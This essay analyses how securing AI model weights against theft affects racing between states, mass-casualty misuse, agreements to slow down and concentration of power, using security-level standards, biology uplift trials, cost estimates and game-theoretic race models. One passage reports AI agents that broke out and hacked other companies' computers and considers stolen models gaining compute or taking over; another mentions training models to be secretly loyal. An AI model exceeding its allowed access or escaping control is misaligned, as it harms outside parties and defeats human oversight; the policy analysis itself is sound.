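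Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. He repeated RAND's suggestion that the research and development might take five years. He thought commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but that SL5 would require government involvement. Dean's twelve months is much shorter because it assumes a top-priority government effort during 2027, and even that may be optimistic for a company starting today.

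The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) gives a better idea of how SL5 would slow researchers down. It proposes a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights stay in even more isolated enclaves, each within a single facility, where only tested and approved code can run. Anyone training or adjusting a model, or studying its internal workings, would have to work inside an enclave. Transfers above a fixed limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft leaves open whether this would make it impossible to train one model across several sites. One speculative solution is for people to carry drives between the sites once a day to exchange updates.

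These restrictions would affect safety research too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the task force behind the draft aims to reach SL5 while maintaining productivity and national competitiveness. If that proves impossible, a government that fears losing the race may refuse to require the only level of security that could stop its rival from stealing the model.

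### What weaker protection still achieves

The strongest rival may be the worst thief, but other thieves matter too, because measuring the lead over the nearest pursuer leaves out harms unrelated to the race. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027, and outside testers find that it could help amateurs design biological weapons. The American government believes that terrorists who obtained its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The terrorists would not need an AI programme of their own, let alone one only two months behind OpenBrain's.

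Aschenbrenner also warned about theft by terrorists, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He compared the problem to nuclear proliferation, which governments try hard to prevent even though a rogue state's arsenal would be much smaller than their own. Nor can developers assume they are already secure against criminals. Ladish described how Lapsus$, a hacking group of mostly teenagers, stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft. The group got into Nvidia by deceiving people, without advanced hacking tools.

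The hardest thief to stop is not always the most dangerous one. Aschenbrenner retells how the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of graphite, a possible reactor material. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and, with no published result to correct them, chose heavy water instead. In Aschenbrenner's account, this mistake doomed their bomb project. The Soviet Union had better spies and later got them into the American project, but Germany was the wartime enemy, so American secrecy was still worth having.

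Weaker protection can also hinder the strongest state, which does not use its full abilities on every target. Aschenbrenner thought China had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, so American companies only had to stay ahead of its current effort. Ladish noted that states can break into almost anything, but at great expense. An attack that exploits an unknown software flaw may reveal the flaw, and finding another can cost millions of dollars. Better security therefore makes a state choose its targets more carefully. RAND describes its grades of attack as thresholds along a continuum, so protection just below SL5 is unlikely to be worthless.

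In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's SL3 security leaves China with perhaps one chance to steal a model. After the theft, China does not get the weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4, although OpenBrain is still below SL5. By August, AI speeds up China's research tenfold, compared with 25-fold in the United States. These outcomes are invented, so they prove nothing about real security. But even people who expected China to steal a leading model thought that protection short of SL5 could preserve part of the lead.

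Much of the work towards the lower levels would be necessary for SL5 anyway. Controlling which employees can copy the weights, for example, is necessary against both China and criminals. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft on an existing American security standard, to which they add requirements, and write that SL5 also needs most of the controls in today's high-security standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call the levels cumulative in their version of the scale, which covers research secrets. The measures at the bottom of that version are close to good industry practice, according to RAND, and most frontier developers may already be taking them.

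However, a developer should not wait to finish one level before starting the next, because secure buildings and new security features in chips take years. The task force wants leading developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Anyone who thinks only China matters is therefore right to want that work to begin now. But that is no reason to leave SL3 unfinished in the meantime, since developers will need most of it for SL5 and it would keep out other dangerous thieves.

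## The case for letting several major powers have the model

Some people think it would be safer to let the leading states obtain the model, because a world in which one major power was far ahead of the rest would be more dangerous than one in which a few had comparable models. They may still want developers to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing it. People who worry most about the strongest rival usually conclude instead that developers should try harder to keep that rival from getting the model.

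Three separate arguments support this position. A rival that cannot examine the leading model may fear the worst and race harder. A country may also have less reason to race if others can immediately copy whatever it builds. Finally, a sole holder might use the model to seize power permanently.

### Fear of a hidden model

Suppose two countries have equally good models, but neither can examine the other's. Each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be a disaster, each will invest more in case it is behind, and each will respond to the other's extra spending. They end up racing although they are level and would both have preferred to go slowly. A country that had stolen its rival's best model would at least know what that model could do.

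*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on how dangerous it is for rivals not to know what the other side has. Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable than a long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage thinks the speed is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Stolen weights might give the thief some of the clarity Kreps wants while also speeding up the race, which worries Brundage.

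Some theoretical work suggests that secrecy makes restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose newest capabilities become visible to rivals only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that a new capability usually exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. It predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would keep their system secret for longer, while using it to build more powerful ones. A spy inside the developer would shorten the delay and so make cheating less attractive.

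But while the thief learns about the developer's model, the developer learns only that its rival now has a better model to work with, so the developer's uncertainty about its rival may increase. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which would make it harder for either side to ease the other's fears.

Better information does not always calm a race either. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms advancing a technology, where each advance raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm can observe, after a delay, whether the other has stopped, and has some degree of trust that the other is rational. If trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. If it is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race until the disaster, and speeding up detection can at first make matters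 worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough. Stolen weights are poor evidence that a rival has stopped, because they show only what it had built by the date of the theft. Discovering the theft would also be unlikely to make the developer more trusting.

A rival government could also examine a model without taking the weights, if the developer let it send requests to the model as paying customers do. But the government could not tell whether it was using the developer's best model, or whether the developer had deliberately weakened it. Cryptography could in principle prove some such claims, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says software-only methods remain extremely expensive for AI. It proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and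 a checking processor to the chips. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, see a political obstacle too, because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would combine openness with strict security. It would let the American and Chinese governments see how each other's computing power is being used, so that they could verify a slowdown without trusting one another. A stolen model could not show whether a rival had stopped. The plan would also secure model weights against states, because a leak would speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. Until such monitoring exists, ordinary spying might help, since a developer's internal test results would relieve much of a rival's uncertainty without giving anybody a copy of the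 model. The argument from fear therefore supports openness about AI capabilities better than it supports leaving the weights easy to steal.

### The value of a lead that others can copy

The second argument would apply even if each side knew exactly what the other had. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if anybody could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only philanthropists would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race would be huge. The real world is somewhere in between, and the post predicts that each improvement in security will make investment and racing more appealing.

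Theft also makes losing less frightening. Let *W* be the value to a country of being the only one with AGI, *L* the value of being the one without it, and *S* the value when both have it. If the loser has a chance *q* of copying the winner's model in time to matter, the winner can expect (1 − *q*)*W* + *qS* and the loser (1 − *q*)*L* + *qS*. The difference is what a country gains by winning rather than losing:

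(1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*).

If theft has a 75 per cent chance of success, the gain from winning is only a quarter of what it would be with perfect security. Cutting that chance to 25 per cent would triple the gain. The formula assumes that the two countries are equally good at stealing and place the same value on each outcome. It also assumes that a stolen copy makes them equals, which is doubtful if one has far more computing power.

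*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses similar reasoning in a game between two agents. If neither races, each gets 3 units of value. An agent that races alone would get 4, but the paper lowers this to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance, partly because others might steal it. An agent then gains nothing by racing if its opponent holds back. But an agent that expects its opponent to race may still prefer to race, because it gets 0 if it is left behind.

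As *Hot Take* admits, real investors do not behave as the argument predicts. State hackers could almost certainly steal from any of the leading companies, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round with the stated aim of building AGI. One likely reason is that customers also rely on the developer's data centres and regular new versions, so a government with a stolen model could not easily win them over. Investors may also expect security to improve. The risk of theft might matter more to governments, because a rival's copy directly reduces their military advantage, but there is little evidence that it has discouraged them from investing either.

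A more serious objection is that security may change in the middle of a race. Suppose a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster. It does so for ordinary commercial reasons, and its weak security does not deter it. China steals the model immediately. The American government is alarmed and imposes strict security, so China cannot copy the next models. Winning is now as valuable as it ever was, but the new security came too late to protect the American lead. China can use the stolen model to catch up, so the United States has to hurry to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets the theft in the AI 2027 scenario similarly, as the trigger for a sprint to copy and scale up the stolen system.

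On this account, the practical choice is whether to have strong security before such a model exists or afterwards. Forcing an unprepared developer to pause while it secures its systems is a doubtful reason to wait. The developer might not pause, especially if progress was fast. Even if it did, the pause might come before it had models good enough to help much with safety research.

A better answer for those who favour sharing is that security able to stop the best state hackers may never arrive. If each major power expects to be able to steal every new model, the incentive argument applies throughout the race. It applies much less if governments expect an emergency programme to end the thefts, because the winner of the last stage would then keep what it built.

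### A theft shortly before superintelligence

How much a theft matters at that stage depends on each side's computing power and how long each step of development takes, as a made-up example illustrates. The leader has a model that can automate about 90 per cent of AI research. Working at full speed, it needs four months to train a much better model and another four to reach superintelligence. Its rival has a fifth of the computing power. If research time is inversely proportional to computing power, each step takes the rival 20 months, so it needs 40 months after stealing the model, compared with the leader's eight. Without a theft, the rival would first spend about 18 months building a model as good as the leader's current one.

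On these central estimates, neither side needs to hurry. Even after a theft, the leader would finish 32 months before its rival. But neither side knows the figures exactly. Suppose each is 80 per cent confident that its own steps will take between half and twice their central estimates, and the other side's between a quarter and four times theirs. If each estimate is off by the same factor at every step, the leader expects to need 4 to 16 months and thinks its rival will need 10 to 160. The rival expects to need 20 to 80 months and thinks the leader will need 2 to 32. Both pairs of ranges overlap, so each side thinks the rival could finish first.

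If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, each side should put the chance at about 9 per cent. That could still be enough to start a race if each government thinks losing would be only somewhat better than extinction.

A cautious leader might plan for a rival that needs only 10 months after a theft. Without a theft, the rival would also have to build the first model itself. If that might take as few as 12 months rather than 18, the leader could plan on 22 months in total. The table gives the leader's margin under these assumptions, both at full speed, which takes eight months, and with half its computing power devoted to safety, which takes 16.

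| Rival's computing power | Theft? | Rival's time on the cautious estimate | Leader's margin at full speed | Leader's margin with half its computing power on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the leader's | Yes | 10 months | 2 months | Rival finishes 6 months earlier |
| One-fifth | No | 22 months | 14 months | 6 months |
| One-tenth | Yes | 20 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| One-tenth | No | 32 months | 24 months | 16 months |

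If the rival has a fifth of the computing power, preventing the theft lets the leader spend heavily on safety without expecting to lose. If it has a tenth, the leader can do so whether or not the theft happens, and the rival's chance of finishing first after a theft falls to about 3 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage over China at about tenfold. The 18-month gap may also be too long, and a shorter lead leaves less for a theft to take away. For both reasons, theft might do less damage than the first two rows suggest.

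In this example, the leader hurries because its rival might need only 10 months, although 40 is more likely. If the leader could monitor the rival's data centres and see that work was proceeding at the expected rate, it could slow down even after a theft. Those who favour sharing are right that uncertainty drives the race, but here it is the leader who is uncertain, and the theft does not reduce that uncertainty.

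Forethought expects stronger security to reduce racing, since the United States could count on keeping more of its lead if China were less likely to steal the weights. China might race harder because it would be further behind. The leader's patience probably matters more, because the leader would normally decide how soon anyone reaches superintelligence. The exception would be if better security frightened China into attacking American data centres.

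### A sole holder's power

Forethought opposed a single Western AGI project mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing projects employ people with the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell advanced AI widely to keep up. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It could also more easily train them to be secretly loyal to a few people, because fewer independent experts could discover it. It would probably work closely with the American government, which would remove another centre of power. At worst, a small group could seize permanent control. Even without a coup, far fewer people would influence humanity's future.

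The argument could be extended from companies to countries. A country that alone had AGI could dictate terms to the others, and a rival with a copy of the model would be better able to refuse. But Forethought's proposed remedies do not depend on theft. It thought that, with government help, several Western projects could keep their weights secure from China while competition among them dispersed power. To stop one project from pulling far ahead, it suggested requiring the leader to offer cheap access to its nearly-best models. It also suggested requiring the leader to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in method. Such rules would let governments decide who qualified as a buyer.

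A foreign rival's copy would do little to protect against a coup at home. Even if China had the model, American leaders could still use it against American citizens, and China's rulers could use their copy to tighten their own control. The copy would also go out of date as the developer improved its models, so a rival without the computing power to improve its copy would have to keep stealing newer models to remain an effective check.

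The major powers may not need the model to protect themselves from conquest. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, or to give it a perfect defence. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the opponent could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Countries without nuclear weapons would be more exposed to a state that alone had the model, but most of them are less able to steal it.

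Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, which may be wrong. A government that mistakenly thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail could attack. He lists reassurance through transparency or technology-sharing agreements among the ways to prevent this. This somewhat supports sharing AI with a frightened rival, but the developer's government would have to offer it openly. A rival that had secretly stolen the model would have no reason to feel reassured about that government's intentions.

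The weight to give the danger of concentrated power depends partly on how likely misalignment is. Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and acknowledged that many people's estimates were higher. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely has a stronger reason to want one careful leader with time to spare, even if that leader might abuse its position.

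### The dispute over nuclear proliferation

Political scientists have long argued about whether peace is more likely when more states have nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz proposed in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might be good, because a government that attacks a nuclear-armed state risks losing its own cities, and even a small chance of that outweighs almost anything it could gain from a war. Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations that handle the weapons have their own routines and interests. They may favour attacking a rival before it is ready, neglect to protect their weapons from a first strike, or cause accidents. Waltz and Sagan set out their positions in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

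Waltz's reasoning is the most obvious precedent for letting several major powers have a frontier model. But it relies on the threat of retaliation, and it is unclear how a copy of an AI model would add to the threat that nuclear weapons already provide. Sagan's objections apply more easily to AI. A security service using a stolen model in secret might skip tests that the developer would have run. A military that expected its rival to reach superintelligence soon would have a motive to strike first, a danger Brundage also raises.

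The comparison with nuclear weapons fails mainly because a stolen model can help its holder build a better one, whereas owning a nuclear weapon does little to help a country make the next. Once a country has several thousand warheads, more add almost nothing to its security, whatever its rival does, so it can safely stop building them. A government with a model that can do AI research may feel unable to stop, because its rival could use an equal model to pull far ahead. Verification also differs, because a government that checks a rival's model by stealing its weights acquires the model, while inspectors who count a country's missiles do not acquire any.

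Computing power could make the two cases more alike. If chips limit AI progress much more than models do, a thief with few chips could not use the weights to keep pace. A theft would then upset the balance less, and governments could concentrate on counting and monitoring chips, which are physical objects like warheads.

### Why the case stops at major states

The arguments for letting several major powers have the model do not support letting criminals or terrorists have it. Keeping a copy from a terrorist group does not make China fear falling behind, and giving the group one would not make winning the race less valuable to the American government. Some who favour sharing among states play down the danger from small groups because they think serious misuse would require expensive computing power. Even if they are right, that is a reason to worry less about such groups, not to want them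 to have a copy. Fearon, who doubts that AGI would upset nuclear deterrence, thinks the main threat it poses to national security is that it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and non-state groups.

Someone who accepted all three arguments could therefore still support SL3, and even SL4. They would disagree with those who fear the strongest rival about SL5, the only level meant to stop that rival's best efforts. But leaving a model open to theft by only the best hackers is a crude way to share it. The governments that hack best get the model, regardless of how careful they would be with it, and the developer's government cannot attach conditions. If the US wanted China to have some access, it could offer inspections or an older model in return for similar access to China's.

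## Which dangers grow with the number of holders

In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about any attempts by China or other hostile parties to steal their models' weights. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the US House committee on competition with China. According to Alper's Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could erase the American lead in AI.

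Partial protection does more against the first danger than the second. Much of the disagreement about partial protection comes from people having different dangers in mind, so it helps to ask whether each danger depends on the number of holders, the worst holder or the strongest rival.

### Mass-casualty misuse

The danger that somebody will use a model to kill very large numbers of people grows most clearly with the number of holders. Most holders would never do this, but a developer cannot know the intentions of everyone who might steal its model, and the more thieves there are, the more likely it is that one of them would.

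The thief must also be able to do something with the model that it could not have done otherwise. Most of the evidence on this concerns biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and set them five tasks based on work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The rest had only the internet. Everybody worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

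Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 people without access (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be chance. However, the group with the models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. In an analysis devised after the main results, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

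The trial therefore suggests that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but it cannot rule out a useful amount of help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks and use newer models.

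Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding the participants back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so this problem may already be smaller.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that practical inexperience provides little protection by itself, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this claim mixed support. Over half of each group succeeded at one task that experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, but about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence.

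Developers' own findings are more worrying when the user is not a novice. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not cross the company's threshold for new ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that the newest automated test it knew of for this higher threshold dated from May.

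These are Anthropic's judgements about its own models, and it did not reach them by watching teams try to build weapons. There is some outside evidence on OpenAI's models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the company's latest flagship highly capable in biology, but not a distinct step change from earlier models. An early version tested with its external filters switched off rarely refused one set of hazardous requests, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. A stolen copy would resemble the versions SecureBio tested without filters. Even the improved refusals might not last, since RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes removing the safeguards from openly available models as trivial and cheap.

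Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, stresses in the same interview that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. The attackers would still have to obtain materials, produce a working weapon and release it. She recommends obstacles at every stage, including screening orders for materials, detecting misuse early and being able to identify the attacker afterwards. Each additional holder adds less danger when these defences work well.

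States already have the laboratories and trained staff that novices lack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites US intelligence agencies' view that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that frontier AI could accelerate them. Khanna's division is therefore too simple, because a state could also steal a model to misuse it.

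For biological weapons, states are probably less of a worry than non-state thieves, because states are easier to deter than terrorists, a contagious disease could kill their own people, and there are many more potential non-state thieves. But the evidence that a model would help is stronger for organised, well-funded teams than for lone amateurs, so the most worrying non-state thieves are competent groups with money. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop such groups.

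### What misuse costs to run

Some people think small groups could not afford to do much damage with a stolen model, because dangerous use would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, which would be hard to fund and even harder to hide. Others reply that a group looking for harmful knowledge needs only a modest number of answers and no longer needs the model once it has them.

Extracting knowledge from a model costs little. The heaviest user in the Hong trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. At RAND's 2024 price of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, that would cost less than $7. If a newer model were a hundred times as expensive, it would still cost less than $700.

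Those prices apply to large data centres that serve many customers at once. A thief running a private copy has to keep the whole model in memory even to ask one question. Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot with weights that anybody can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. At one byte each, these parameters, which are the numbers that make up the weights, would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory.

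Suppose, for a rough estimate, that each chip can hold 100 gigabytes of the weights and costs $5 an hour to rent. A thief would need 28 chips, at $140 an hour, to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Renting them for 156 hours, the total length of the trial's sessions, would cost about $22,000. Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the cost. A criminal syndicate with the budget for an OC3 operation could probably afford to question the model as well as steal it.

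The estimate of hundreds of millions is more realistic for other uses. On the same assumptions, running one set of 28 chips for a year would cost about $1.2 million, and a hundred sets would cost about $123 million. A thief might need a hundred sets to have thousands of copies do AI research or look for weaknesses in other people's computers. Training a better model would cost even more. Both sides are therefore partly right. The price of computing limits what a small thief can do, but it does little to prevent misuse that depends on a few good answers.

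A misuser may not need to steal the weights, and theft protection does not prevent leaks of the model's answers. When contractors used Mythos Preview without its biological filters in 2026, Anthropic could cut off their access, but it could not have erased any answers that a malicious contractor had saved.

### Losing control of a careless holder's copy

A holder may cause a disaster without intending any harm if the model acts against instructions or breaks out of the systems it is running on. Well-funded developers have already had accidents of this kind. The American senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to three company heads in August that OpenAI had lost control of a model, which then hacked into another company's computers, and that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar cases after internal reviews. This was a political letter about pausing AI, and "lost control" was his description.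 But Alper also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed break-ins by their AI agents, and that Meta and Google have seen similar behaviour.

A thief would probably do worse than these companies. It would know less about how the developer trained the model, and it might have fewer people able to supervise it. It would also have good reason to keep quiet about an accident, because reporting one would reveal the theft. If it kept quiet, other holders would learn nothing from the accident.

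The effect of adding more thieves depends on how much computing power each one has. Suppose that the chance of losing control of the model rises in proportion to the computing power a holder devotes to it, and that thieves' carelessness makes each unit they use five times as dangerous as the developer's. The developer has 100 units, a state thief has 20, and ten criminal groups have 0.01 each. The state then adds as much danger as the developer, since 20 × 5 = 100. The ten groups together add only 0.5, or 0.25 per cent of the combined danger from the developer and the state. Even if each unit the groups used were fifty times as dangerous as the developer's, they would add only 2.5 per cent.

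These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the holder's own computers limit how much harm a model can do. The break-ins reported in 2026 make that assumption doubtful. A model that can hack into outside systems might gain more computing power. If it did, even a small group's copy could cause serious harm, and each additional holder would add more danger than the example suggests.

Small holders may still add to the risk of a model taking over. Some people doubt this because they think a model capable of taking over from a modest set of computers would already have done so from the developer's far larger data centres. That seems right if every copy has the same fault and nobody corrects it. But the developer may notice warning signs and retrain the model while the thief keeps using the faulty version. There may also be a period in which a model is dangerous but people can still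 stop it, and a careless holder might not notice anything wrong in time to raise the alarm, as a careful one could.

On balance, the worst holder for this danger is a reckless state with large data centres. Excluding several such states would reduce the danger, unless all the copies would fail together anyway. Excluding criminals helps much less, so SL4 would do more against this danger than SL3, unless the models can acquire computing power for themselves.

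### A race that leaves less time for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

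A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Whether capability or risk-taking matters more depends on *μ*. When *μ* is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ so much that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

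The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If all the teams choose the same *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

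*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams increase the danger because each team is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the risk it would run by winning unsafely. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 80 per cent with five and 90 per cent with ten.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table gives values from their formulas, with enmity set at 0.5.

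| What the teams know | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 6, two teams | *μ* = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

When risk-taking matters a lot (*μ* = 1), five teams are more dangerous than two, whatever the teams know about capability. When capability matters much more (*μ* = 6), more teams do not always mean more danger. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, they all choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own, five teams are safer than two, because only teams with low capability cut corners and with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once *μ* passes about 3.8.

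The case in which every team's capability is known is the most useful for thinking about theft. The most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If the runner-up steals the leader's model and cuts the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If a weaker team steals the model but remains behind the runner-up, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

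In this version, the danger depends on the strongest rival. More teams make it worse only because the best two are likely to be closer together. With *n* teams, the average gap between those two is *μ*/(*n* + 1), or a third of *μ* for two teams and a sixth for five. A criminal group with a stolen model and 28 rented chips does not count as a team here, because it has no realistic chance of building the next system first. Among non-state thieves, only a rival AI company with its own data centres could matter.

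The model leaves out the many stages of a race between AI developers, where what each developer spends on safety at one stage affects what it can build at the next. The teams' capabilities are also independent in the model, whereas theft makes the thief's capability depend on the leader's. The model doesn't give real values for *μ* or *e*. But it does show why a shorter lead can be dangerous even when no team wants a disaster. This is consistent with the earlier example of two countries approaching superintelligence, where a theft could leave the leader with no time for safety work.

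The paper's results on information complicate the case for letting rivals see one another's models. The danger is lowest, or tied for lowest, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when each team already knows its own capability, as developers largely do, revealing every team's capability to all can lower or raise the danger. In the table's two-team results, it lowers the danger from 56 to 42 per cent when *μ* is 1 and raises it from 2.1 to 8.1 per cent when *μ* is 6.

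### Agreeing to slow down

Holders who want to escape the race might agree to slow down. People often show that more holders make this harder by counting the pairs among them. With *n* holders there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two holders make one pair, five make 10 and ten make 45. By this count, keeping the model from five of ten would-be holders would remove 35 of the 45 relationships that could go wrong.

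Counting pairs makes sense if every holder must check on every other. Ten governments that each insisted on inspecting the others would need 45 mutual arrangements. If they all trusted one international inspectorate, they would need only ten, one for each government. Counting pairs also gives every pair equal weight, although an agreement between two small states would matter far less than one between the United States and China.

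The choice of measure affects which thieves seem most worth excluding. Counting pairs of holders makes the early exclusions look most valuable, because going from ten holders to nine removes nine pairs, while going from three to two removes only two. But if each holder independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, as before, going from ten holders to nine raises the chance that all of them comply from 35 to 39 per cent, while going from three to two raises it from 73 to 81 per cent. The later exclusions therefore help more by this measure, which is the better guide because the aim is for the pause to hold. The pair count is more useful for estimating the work of negotiating and monitoring an agreement.

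Neither measure should include holders that cannot continue frontier development. A terrorist group with a few dozen chips does not have to join a pause on training larger models, because it could not train one. It could still misuse its copy during the pause, but that is a separate danger. A state that has stolen the model and has large data centres must join, but if it stole the model secretly, the other participants may not know to invite it.

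Khanna's efforts suggest that even a few parties may be too many when they distrust one another. He asked the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to join American developers in slowing down until safeguards could catch up. According to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, none had answered by his deadline of 22 September 2026. He wrote again to ask whether they would help develop ways to verify an agreement and admit independent inspectors. Their silence is weak evidence about what China's government would accept, because the request came from an opposition member of the US Congress.

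Khanna concluded that the American and Chinese governments should sign a binding treaty. This would also reduce the number of pairs that matter. The five American and three Chinese companies that received his letters form 28 pairs, but if each government can control its own companies, only the pair of governments matters. Some employees want government help for similar reasons. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they had asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down.

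Whether the holders can agree therefore depends on how many of them have enough computing power to continue, and on whether the strongest rivals trust one another. Keeping the model from additional states makes an agreement easier, but it cannot produce one between the United States and China. In his letters to the Chinese companies, Khanna argued that neither country wins if people lose control of AI. This gives both governments a reason to negotiate, whichever is ahead.

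### Power in one holder's hands

Theft might reduce only one of the five dangers, the seizure of power by a sole holder. That danger is therefore part of the case for letting several major powers have the model. But most thieves would not reduce it. A government or company that wanted to use AI to dominate others would need enough computing power to run the model on a huge scale in its armed forces, police and AI research. Only an opponent with comparable resources could use the same model to resist, so even a dozen criminal groups with their own copies would not restrain it.

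The first strong rival to get the model therefore matters much more than any later one. If a leader has 100 units of computing power and its rivals have 40, 10 and 5, the first rival supplies 40 of the opposition's 55 units. The two smaller rivals might still be useful as allies or as refuges for people fleeing a dictatorship, but this is a much weaker argument than the one for having at least one rival.

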